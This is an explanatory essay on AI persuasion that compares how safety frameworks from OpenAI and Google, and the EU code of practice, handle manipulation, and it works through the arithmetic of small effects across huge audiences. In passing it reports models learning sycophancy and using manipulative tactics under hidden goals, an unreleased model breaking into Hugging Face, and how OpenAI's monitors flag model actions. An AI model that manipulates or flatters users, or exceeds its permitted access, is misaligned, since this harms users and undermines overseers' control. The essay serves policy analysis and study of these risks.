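# AI persuasion: capability thresholds for single models and harms that add up across deployment

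## Capability thresholds and two ways persuasion can do harm

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these assistants about medicines, investments and elections, and the answers sometimes change their minds. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier.

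The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to look for dangerous abilities in new models and to add protections where they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the dangers they most often cover. Only some cover persuasion. Whether more of them should depends on whether the harm comes from the most that a single model can achieve or from slight influence on very many people that adds up.

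### How a release gate works

A release gate is a rule that requires a developer to test a model before release and withhold it if it exceeds a set level of ability and lacks adequate safeguards. The gate has four steps, and the standard example is a gate for biological weapons.

The developer begins with a threat model, which describes how the harm would come about. For example, someone with basic scientific training wants to make a known pathogen, lacks the practical knowledge, and gets it from an AI model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

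The capability threshold is the level of ability at which that story becomes realistic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, places it where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm compared with existing tools. The comparison is needed because a model that only repeats a textbook gives an attacker nothing new. OpenAI similarly sets its biological threshold at meaningful help to a novice beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide.

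The developer then tests the model. OpenAI's biological tests cover the process from the first idea for a weapon to its release, including troubleshooting laboratory work. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better ways to draw it out.

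If the model is over the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or delays. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, then describes a second threshold for whether the model is acceptable to deploy with its safeguards in place. The safeguards may include training the model to refuse, watching for misuse, and restricting access to trusted users. OpenAI went through this step in 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the company's highest cybersecurity level and required stronger safeguards. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported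 that OpenAI released the model within days, about a month after pausing it.

Capability thresholds suit biological weapons because one capable model and one malicious user could be enough to cause a disaster. Even a hundred million students asking about cell division would add almost nothing to the risk. The risk depends mainly on how much the model could help its most dangerous user, which the developer can estimate before anyone outside the company uses the model. Waiting for evidence of harm from actual use would be dangerous because that evidence could be an epidemic.

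In practice, capability thresholds are less clear-cut than this. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most quick biological tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic put the safeguards in place anyway, as a precaution. It has also loosened its commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the company dropped its pledge to pause if it could not build adequate protections in time, reasoning that pausing alone would give the lead to less careful rivals. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting its own framework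 too. Biological risk is also hard to test, so the difficulty of testing persuasion is not, by itself, much of a reason to treat it differently.

### What the main terms mean

Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A doctor who talks a patient into a vaccination is persuading, and so is a swindler. Harmful manipulation is the narrower category of influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses and leads to harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments that a person can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses the person's reasoning. They count bypassing it as a harm in itself, and assess separately whether the person ends up worse off. The distinction is hard to apply, and Bengio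 and colleagues note that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends.

The persuasive effect of a message or conversation is the average change in belief or behaviour that it causes, measured against a control group and usually given in percentage points. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, 2,190 participants talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. After three exchanges their belief had fallen by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. This effect was large and arguably good, so the size of an effect is not enough to show whether it is harmful.

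Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a model uses manipulative tactics, called its propensity, and how well those tactics work. In conversations about public policy, a model explicitly told to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt did so in 30.3% of its replies. When given a hidden goal but no such instructions, it used them in 8.8%. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than a set of written information cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. At least on policy questions, counting manipulative tactics would have been a poor way to predict whose minds would change.

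Reach is the number of people who encounter a system's output. Exposure is how often or how long one person encounters potentially persuasive output. A video that ten million people watch once has wide reach but little exposure per person. A companion app with ten thousand users who talk to it for two hours a day has much smaller reach but far more exposure per person.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer trains an overwhelming persuader, a model that changes almost anyone's mind about almost anything in one conversation. A single criminal with access could talk a bank's staff into emptying its accounts, or an officer into giving up secrets. As with the pathogen, one model and one bad user would be enough, even without a large audience, and the damage might be complete before anybody noticed. OpenAI once had a threshold of roughly this kind, the "Critical" level for persuasion in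 its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A test before release would also work well here, because an effect this large would show up in a study with a few dozen volunteers.

Now suppose instead that a slightly slanted assistant has 300 million users, and when they ask about a disputed reform, it describes one side a little more warmly than the other. Support among its users moves by a tenth of a percentage point, which is 300,000 people if the small effects all go the same way. Each reply might be accurate, and a reviewer could read thousands of them without finding anything that counts as manipulation.

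The usual test before release would miss this. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, a simple experiment needs about four million people in each group to reliably detect a shift of 0.1 percentage points. The study by Akbulut and colleagues, which was large for the field, had 10,101 participants in all. The harm also doesn't require a leap in ability, since an older, weaker model with the same slant and audience might do just as much.

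Actual models fall between these two. In the studies that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, AI-written messages and conversations on political and policy questions shifted opinion by about 9 to 21 points, which is far more than a tenth of a point but far short of changing almost anyone's mind. But the participants were in an experiment with the material in front of them. Outside experiments, people hear competing views and may have more to lose by changing their beliefs, and the same review found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective in the real world. Much of the dispute is about how much of the laboratory effect persists there.

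### Three claims and the policy they are meant to support

In the case against gating persuasion, the slanted assistant is the typical danger. This argument conflates three claims that could each be true or false independently of the others.

The exposure claim is that harm depends on how many people encounter the output and how often, even if the average effect each time is small. Akbulut and colleagues allow for this when they say that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society. But the small effects would not add up to a large one if they faded before the next exposure, or if they pushed different users in opposite directions and cancelled out.

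The design claim is that harm depends on the product around the model, including whether it remembers past conversations, how warm its manner is, and whether the company makes money by keeping people talking. Researchers can test this by holding the model fixed and changing the product. Either this claim or the exposure claim could be true without the other. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which products that developers had optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. Such an app could seriously harm a few people even if its total audience stayed small. However, if a company trains its model on users' approval, the model itself may learn to flatter and agree, a tendency known as sycophancy. That is partly a product decision, but it changes the model, so a test before release could find it.

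The distribution claim is about how output reaches people, whether through the assistant already on their phone, a social media feed, a paid campaign or a network of fake accounts. It differs from the exposure claim, which is about the effect of a given amount of contact rather than the reasons for it. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. If that is right, a better model does little for a propagandist without an audience, but the same improvement matters much more in a product that hundreds of millions of people already use. Researchers can examine this by tracing who saw a piece of content. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little evidence that people had shared the material widely.

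All three are somewhat plausible, and the industry accepts part of the general point. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how use after deployment changes a system's effect on society. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further, stating that post-deployment monitoring and other system-level measures are the best way to address many manipulation risks, "rather than model evaluations before deployment". Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system's use and effects after release in order to act on the findings.

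The conclusion does not follow from the three claims. If harm grows with reach multiplied by the effect of each exposure, a test of that effect measures one of the two factors. A huge audience makes the result more important, provided the test is precise enough to be useful. The conclusion therefore needs the further premise that the tests reveal too little about real use to justify holding a model back.

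The argument also needs premises about monitoring. Monitoring has to be able to detect the harm, but a log of conversations does not show what users would have believed without them. Somebody then has to be willing to act on the finding, possibly against the company's commercial interest, while acting still helps. A developer can change a hosted assistant overnight, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and nobody can rerun an election because a slant was discovered afterward. The Frontier Model Forum lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when developers need to test. The argument must rule out an overwhelmingly persuasive model as well, since monitoring would discover it too late.

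The word "rather" also matters, because it presents monitoring as a replacement for the test. Under OpenAI's own 2025 framework, monitoring for misuse is one of the safeguards that can allow the deployment of a model that reaches the biological capability threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of protection from training to deployment. A company could add monitoring for persuasion and keep the test. To justify dropping the test, it would have to show that the burden of testing outweighs the benefit.

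No single kind of evidence settles these questions. Framework texts show what companies have promised, but not whether they keep to it. Arithmetic shows how large a total harm would be under given assumptions, but researchers still have to check those assumptions. Controlled experiments are the best evidence that a conversation changed someone's mind, but most are short. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tested many models for persuasion, acknowledges that a single session cannot fully assess the risk of mass manipulation. Researchers also cannot ethically cause serious harm, so they measure substitutes such as willingness to give up part of a small bonus. Experiments on product features can separate the product's effects from the model's, but only for the features and weeks they cover. Studies of reach count everyone who came across something, including the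 many who will have scrolled past it unmoved. Records from deployed chatbots contain real conversations and real injuries, including rare, severe cases that no experiment could ethically produce, but they usually lack a comparison group, so they cannot show what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

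## What safety frameworks and EU rules say about persuasion

OpenAI has changed its written position on persuasion twice. In December 2023 it listed persuasion among four risks that could block a model's release. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the list. In May 2026 it returned to the subject, now called harmful manipulation, but argued that tests before release were mostly the wrong tool. Google added a manipulation threshold in September 2025, and the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for companies to set one. Much of the disagreement comes from how each text defines the harm, because some definitions exclude small effects on many people before anyone has measured them.

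### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and spread without human help. It defined persuasive ability by the quality of human persuasion that a model could reproduce at almost no cost. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as one-to-one conversations with voters or a highly polished podcast, and that a model makes all persuasion up to its own level nearly free.

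| Level | What the model's content can match | What OpenAI expected to follow | Could OpenAI release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common | Yes |
| Medium | An ordinary newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person | Cheap help for scams, biased journalism and election campaigns | Yes |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | Only once safeguards lowered the risk to medium |
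| Critical | No human equivalent: almost anyone would act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Only once safeguards lowered the risk to medium, and development would pause until they lowered it to high |

The medium level in OpenAI's 2023 framework already describes harm from volume. OpenAI compared a model at this level to a large, very cheap workforce of moderate skill. The company had recognized that ordinary persuasion becomes a different problem when it costs almost nothing, and had included this in a capability threshold. However, medium was also the highest level at which a model could be released, so the framework would have held back a model with very large effects but did not restrict harm from volume alone.

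The high level is hard to test because a president or the leader of a mass movement changes a country partly through argument and partly through fame, airtime and an organisation. An experiment comparing a model's text with the leader's would leave out most of what makes the leader effective. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels were speculative and expected to refine them.

The critical level is the closest any framework has come to describing the overwhelming persuader, but it requires a model that works on "almost anyone". A model that talked one bank clerk in ten into a fraudulent transfer would be very dangerous but would not meet that requirement. It would have to count as high, a level that compares the model's persuasiveness to a national figure's and has little to do with fraud. OpenAI did include tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or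 information) in the persuasion category, but none of the four levels specifies how successful the model would have to be at fraud.

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework findings with several major releases, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI followed its own rule for releasing models, it must have rated each one's persuasion risk medium or lower after safeguards.

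### The five criteria of 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 framework replaced the four levels with two, high and critical, and introduced five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Only a danger that met all five would get thresholds and mandatory tests. OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without explaining which criteria they failed. The slanted assistant with 300 million users can serve as a test case for these criteria.

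- The risk has to be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the ability to severe harm. The assistant probably passes, although the path is long: a warmer description, a changed vote, a different law, and then whatever damage the law does.
- It has to be measurable, through tests of ability that closely track the potential for severe harm. Here the assistant fails. The harm depends on the direction of the slant and the size of the audience, and a test of how persuasive the model can be reveals neither.
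- It has to be severe by OpenAI's standard of thousands of casualties or enormous economic damage. A distorted election is not in itself either of these. Scattered deaths could qualify, though. If bad medical advice from the assistant killed one user in 100,000, that would be 3,000 deaths, and OpenAI's definition does not require them to happen in one event.
- It has to be net new, so that nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021. Newspapers, advertisers and social networks were shifting opinion long before then. But OpenAI also accepts an outcome as new if its scale, its cost or the kind of person behind it is new, and private conversations with 300 million people arguably meet that condition.
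- The harm has to be instantaneous or irremediable. A slow drift in opinion is not instantaneous. It becomes irremediable once it has swung an election.

OpenAI could therefore exclude the slanted assistant under its own criteria, mainly because its harm is hard to measure. The overwhelming persuader meets every criterion except perhaps plausibility. It would do its damage at once, a small experiment would detect it, and nothing like it existed in 2021. OpenAI itself had described such a model as a means of controlling whole states, which would surely be severe. It's reasonable to doubt that such a model is coming, but the 2025 framework has a second list, called research categories, for abilities that do not yet meet the criteria but might contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to that list and left persuasion off it. The argument about slow, dispersed harm supports removing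 the slanted assistant, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also removed the overwhelming persuader.

A small part of the old persuasion category remains in long-range autonomy, one of the research categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction, and OpenAI's description of it includes successful social engineering where an attack needs it.

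OpenAI's second reason for the removal was that many persuasion problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples, it cited its work on industry standards for showing where content came from and its support for state legislation on the same subject. This reason is weaker than the first, because a danger can need both a response from society and testing by the company. In the same document, OpenAI calls for better pandemic preparedness in case a model reaches the critical level for biology, and it still tests models for biological ability.

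Instead of the threshold, OpenAI relied on its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The restrictions and investigations deal with customers who misuse the product, so protection against a slant in the assistant itself comes from the Model Spec and OpenAI's research on bias. OpenAI also committed to keep studying how persuasive its models are. Since April 2025, however, the Preparedness Framework has not required it to hold back a model it finds to be unusually persuasive.

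In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi listed persuasion among several key risk areas that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded, under the heading "Persuaded to Not Worry About It". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also critical, focused on the remaining dangers and expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds can miss the effects of wide use, which supports part of OpenAI's reasoning, though the Forum speaks for the industry. OpenAI defends its short list by saying that a high bar keeps attention on the most severe risks. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't explain why persuasion could not be a research category.

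### Google's manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google was adding a "critical capability level", Google's term for a capability threshold, for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the level and still labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if, in its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. Google does not quantify "substantially" or list the situations, so testers have to decide what would count. Experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are one way to make these criteria more concrete.

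Parts of this definition suit harm that builds up. Because Google refers to a course of interactions, a test could follow someone through weeks of conversation instead of measuring the effect of one message. Google also asks how much harm to expect compared with a world without generative AI, and does not require the harm to come from one event. But the slanted assistant would still not meet the definition, since a shift of a tenth of a percentage point is hardly a substantial change in belief. Google classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who exploit a model, and no such actor is involved if an assistant picks up a slant by accident in training.

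Google considers the size of a model's audience only if the model reaches one of its capability levels. Before the first general release of a new frontier model, Google assesses the model's abilities against these levels. If the model reaches none of them, Google deems the risk acceptable, reasoning that the model should be unable to contribute substantially to serious harm. If it reaches one, Google then weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, what competing models can do, and how often people have misused similar models.

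Suppose one model falls slightly short of the manipulation level and goes to 500 million people, while another slightly exceeds it and goes to 100,000 business customers. Under Google's rule, audience size matters only for the second model. Checking capability before audience size makes sense for biological weapons, where the number of ordinary users hardly matters, but with persuasion every extra user adds to the total effect. The rule leaves out audience size for the models whose harm would depend on it most.

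Comparing a model with its competitors causes a similar problem. Google may judge that its own release adds little risk if an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already publicly available. This reasoning works for instructions that an attacker needs to obtain only once, but less well for a popular assistant, because the existence of another persuasive model does not protect the people who use Google's.

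Google's assessment of "acceptable" covers only the risks in this framework, and the company has other rules for lesser harms. It can also revise an assessment based on what it learns after release. In version 3.1 it added a lower set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Such a threshold might apply to a moderately persuasive model with a huge audience. So far Google has set them for weapons and for the risks of AI research and misaligned models, and has left open whether to add more.

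Google explicitly discusses slow harm in its recommendations on theft, which say how strongly companies should protect a model's parameters from thieves and disloyal employees at each critical level. For manipulation, Google argues that the "lower velocity" of the harm and society's ability to defend itself count against very expensive protection. In other words, it expects manipulation to do its damage slowly enough for people to respond.

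OpenAI's fifth criterion rests on a similar idea but has a much larger consequence, because OpenAI uses speed to help decide whether to track a danger at all. Google tests for manipulation regardless and uses speed only to limit the cost of security. Version 3.1 of Google's framework recommends the same security level for manipulation as for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google cites no evidence that the harm would be slow. That assumption is reasonable for an assistant with slanted views but poor for a model with overwhelming persuasive power. Even if the harm is slow, that helps only if somebody notices it in time to act.

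### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

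The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model makes possible "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". This distortion may target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code singles out conversations with several exchanges, and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. The definition appears to cover both invented cases, since the slanted assistant reaches a large population and the overwhelming persuader could target a few decision-makers.

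However, the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that somebody intends the distortion, which narrows the definition. An accidental slant fits it poorly, and so does flattery that a model has learned because users reward it. The Code can also cover such cases through its requirement that companies look for systemic risks of their own models beyond the four it names. Its examples include risks to public mental health and to democratic processes.

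The choice of route affects what a company must do. For each of the four named risks, it must define risk tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's present level. For other risks, a company may use a different criterion, but only if tiers do not suit the risk. The drafters therefore accepted that capability thresholds may not work for every danger, but they did not extend the exception to manipulation, which is one of the four named risks.

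Companies can still take reach into account, because a tier may include a model's propensities, risk estimates and other suitable measures as well as its capabilities. The European Commission also lists the number of users as a source of risk, and dependence on reach as a characteristic that helps make a risk systemic. A company could set a tier at, say, a five-point shift on policy questions in a product with more than 100 million users. Its decision would then depend on both the model's tested effect and the size of its audience.

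The Code's definition of systemic risk fits dispersed harm poorly, because such a risk is supposed to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the slanted assistant could run on an older one. Companies can't use this point to avoid assessing manipulation, because the Code names it outright. The second route has no similar safeguard, so a company could argue that emotional dependence on chatbots is not specific to its newest model and therefore falls outside the Code.

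Signatories must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market. It includes tests of the model and an estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is, though the estimate can be as simple as a rating of "moderate". Monitoring and incident reports are in addition to this assessment.

Companies and officials are still working out how to test for manipulation. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes the third meeting of the Code's signatories, where participants discussed realistic scenarios for chatbots, other companies' applications, and agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Separating these settings is useful because people encounter the model differently in each. A chatbot's user has chosen to ask it something. In another company's application, that company writes the instructions and finds the audience.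 An agent may send messages to people who never chose to deal with an AI system. Testers can reproduce each situation before release, and so examine part of what the claims about design and distribution cover, but they can only forecast how many people will end up in each one.

### OpenAI's return to the subject in 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework as an account of how it meets legal requirements, chiefly California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code. It said the Preparedness Framework, which still had no persuasion category, remained the foundation of its own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI thus returned to addressing manipulation as a legal obligation, without announcing any change in its view of the danger.

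In the new document, OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. The opening words closely follow the EU's definition, but OpenAI omits beliefs, decision-makers and conversations with several exchanges. The remaining definition mostly covers organised campaigns. The case for monitoring is strongest for these, because their operators need distribution and leave traces that investigators can follow across many accounts. Looking for campaigns would not find a lonely user who gradually adopts a chatbot's opinions, because that user is not part of one.

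The document also defines the harm more narrowly in one respect. OpenAI's description of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or more than a billion dollars of damage, "arising from a single incident". These numbers are far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but the single-incident condition is new. The 3,000 scattered deaths from bad medical advice would count as severe harm under the 2025 definition, but each could be a separate incident. OpenAI does not strictly exclude them, since it gives the single incident as one example of systemic risk. However, it sets numbers only for single incidents, so its staff would have no agreed figure for judging harm that is spread out.

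For each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three risk tiers with examples and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It gives harmful manipulation one paragraph and no tiers. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is exploratory because the field is so new. That doesn't fully explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too. It could also have started with the four levels of persuasion it wrote in 2023.

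OpenAI states its preference for monitoring with varying confidence. It writes in its general discussion of risk that many manipulation risks "are best addressed" through system-wide measures, but in the passage on tiers that they "may be best addressed" that way. The document cites no evidence for either claim. The more cautious one is easier to accept, particularly because OpenAI's example is influence operations and the definition it has to satisfy is broader.

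OpenAI's published framework seems to fall short of the EU Code because it lacks the measurable tiers for manipulation and the risk estimate that the Code requires. The public document is only a summary, and the EU's AI Office receives the full version, so OpenAI may still be meeting its commitments. But OpenAI describes its whole approach to manipulation as early-stage, so the full version is unlikely to contain a finished set of tiers. The newness of the field is a poor reason to delay them, because the Code's preamble calls for precaution where scientific data are too limited for a complete assessment.

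CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a presentation the AI Office gave when the signatories met again in July 2026, on analysing how people use models after release. In CADE's account, such information can "complement" evaluations before deployment. EU officials have not endorsed monitoring as a substitute for testing. The Office also warned companies to use clauses that let them proceed because a competitor has released something unsafe only in exceptional cases.

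OpenAI may change its position again when it revises the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, most of the framework dates from December 2023, and OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI announced the revision in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing Astra's cyber abilities and an incident in which one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The announcement contains nothing about persuasion.

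It does show how OpenAI monitors a danger it regards as urgent. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

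The Governance Framework's passage on harmful manipulation has no comparable trigger, deadline or required response. A trigger would be hard to write because the detectors in OpenAI's research systems detect actions by the model, such as stealing data or gaining access without permission. Manipulation also depends on how the user responds, and the same sentence may mislead one person, inform another and have no effect on a third.

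## The arithmetic of small effects on many people

A release gate for persuasion would test how strongly one model can influence people. The total influence of a product also depends on how many people use it, how long the influence lasts and whether it pushes everyone the same way. A simple formula combines these factors:

net people moved = reach × persuasive effect × share that persists × net direction

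In this formula, the persuasive effect is the change in the share of people who hold a view or take an action, so an effect of 0.1 percentage points means one person in a thousand changes sides. The share that persists is the fraction of those people who still hold the new view when it matters, for example on election day. Net direction is 0 when equal numbers of people move each way, and 1 when everyone who moves goes the same way. At 0.1, 55% of them go one way and 45% the other.

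Many experiments record opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 instead. An average shift of 10 points on such a scale could mean that most people moved a little and hardly anyone changed sides, so researchers can't use that number directly in the formula.

The table compares a strong persuader that has a small audience with the slanted assistant, assuming that all of the influence persists.

| Product | Reach | Persuasive effect | Net direction | Net people moved |
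|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong persuader | 100,000 | 10 points | 1 | 10,000 |
| Slanted assistant | 300 million | 0.1 points | 1 | 300,000 |
| Slanted assistant, with most of the influence cancelling | 300 million | 0.1 points | 0.1 | 30,000 |

The assistant's effect is a hundred times weaker than the strong persuader's, but its audience is 3,000 times larger, so it moves more people even when nine-tenths of its influence cancels out. If only a third of the remaining influence lasted, though, the total would fall to 10,000, the same as the strong persuader's. A test of persuasive ability would give the developer only one of the four numbers needed to rank these products. The formula also counts all changed minds equally, regardless of how much harm each change does. If the strong persuader is talking people out of their savings, 10,000 victims could easily be worse than 300,000 people who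 feel slightly warmer about a tax reform.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied the first two factors to Facebook data. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines and measured how the headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, and combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the intention to vaccinate more per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged misleading stories lowered it 46 times as much in total. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from a research centre at the University of Minnesota, puts the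 reduction at 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user for unflagged stories and 0.05 for flagged ones.

These totals are estimates. Participants read the headlines because researchers asked them to, and they reported whether they intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. The comparison also covers only stories that discouraged vaccination, so it omits the effect of any that encouraged it. The 46-fold gap is more trustworthy than either total because most of these weaknesses affect both kinds of story. Facebook's fact-checkers had been looking for the most false content, but most of the estimated harm came from stories they had not flagged.

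### Repeated exposure

People may use an assistant every day, but multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations would usually overstate the total effect, partly because persuasion saturates. Suppose that 5% of users are open to changing their minds on some question, and that each conversation persuades a tenth of those not yet persuaded. The first conversation persuades 0.5% of users. After ten conversations, multiplication gives 5%, but the true figure is 5% × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 3.3%. After fifty, multiplication gives 25%, which is five times the share of users who could change their minds at all.

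Influence also fades between conversations. With weekly conversations, the total effect levels off at the gain from each conversation divided by the fraction of the total that fades each week. If each conversation adds 0.1 points and half of the total fades before the next one, it levels off at 0.2 points. If only 5% fades, it levels off at 2 points, twenty times the effect that an experiment with a single conversation would measure.

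Researchers don't yet know which of these cases is closer to reality. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, cite a 1980 psychology experiment in which repetition made a message more persuasive, but only up to a point. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point to research suggesting that familiarity alone can make a claim more believable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the effects of both AI and human persuaders shrank substantially within months, and left open whether further conversations would sustain or increase them.

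The order of conversations may matter as well. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. A request can become more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, and a later reply can correct an earlier mistake. If so, no single number describes the effect of one exposure, and a study would have to follow the same people over time.

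### A threshold on effect alone

Suppose a release gate stops any model whose persuasive effect is above a threshold. A model just below the threshold passes. If its influence lasts and always pushes people in the same direction, the number of people it persuades is the threshold multiplied by the number of users. This maximum rises with every new user, so the threshold does not cap the total. To keep the total below a limit, the threshold has to be that limit divided by the number of users.

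If the limit is one million people moved, a product with a billion users needs a threshold of 0.1 percentage points, which is far below what an experiment of ordinary size can detect. A billion users is realistic, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users by late 2025, according to *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026). With 20 million users, the same limit allows an effect of 5 points. With half a million users, no threshold is needed, because even a model that convinced every user could not move a million people. A threshold of 5 points would let a product with a billion users move 50 million people. Any single threshold will therefore be too lax for the largest products or needlessly strict for the smallest.

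A developer could lower the threshold as the expected audience grows, which the EU Code would allow, but audiences change after release. Under the one-million limit, a product that launches with 50 million users may have an effect of up to 2 points. If it grows to 500 million users, the permitted effect falls to 0.2 points, so a model that passed its test can exceed the limit without changing. A sensible rule would require a new test whenever the audience outgrew the forecast. Audience size is relatively easy to monitor because companies already count their users.

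Several models can also each stay below the limit but exceed it together. If five companies each have an assistant with 200 million users and an effect of 0.4 percentage points in the same direction, each assistant moves 800,000 people and stays below the limit. Together they move four million, or somewhat fewer if their audiences overlap and some people have already changed their minds. A single company can also exceed the limit if it compares each new version only with the previous one. Five small increases can each pass even though the company would have rejected them as a single change.

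*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), a report from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), draws a parallel with chemical safety. Early EU laws dealt with particular substances and isolated hazards. They proved inadequate for widespread, repeated exposure to many chemicals at once, so the EU adopted broader rules that address the combined risk. No single developer's framework could do the same for persuasion, because a company can test its own models but doesn't know how its rivals' models affect the same population.

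### Earlier versions of the argument

In the 1980s, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at low risk of a disease can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, about 0.7 per 1,000 births, but because they had 78% of all babies, they had about half of those with the condition. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher risk but accounted for only 13% of cases.

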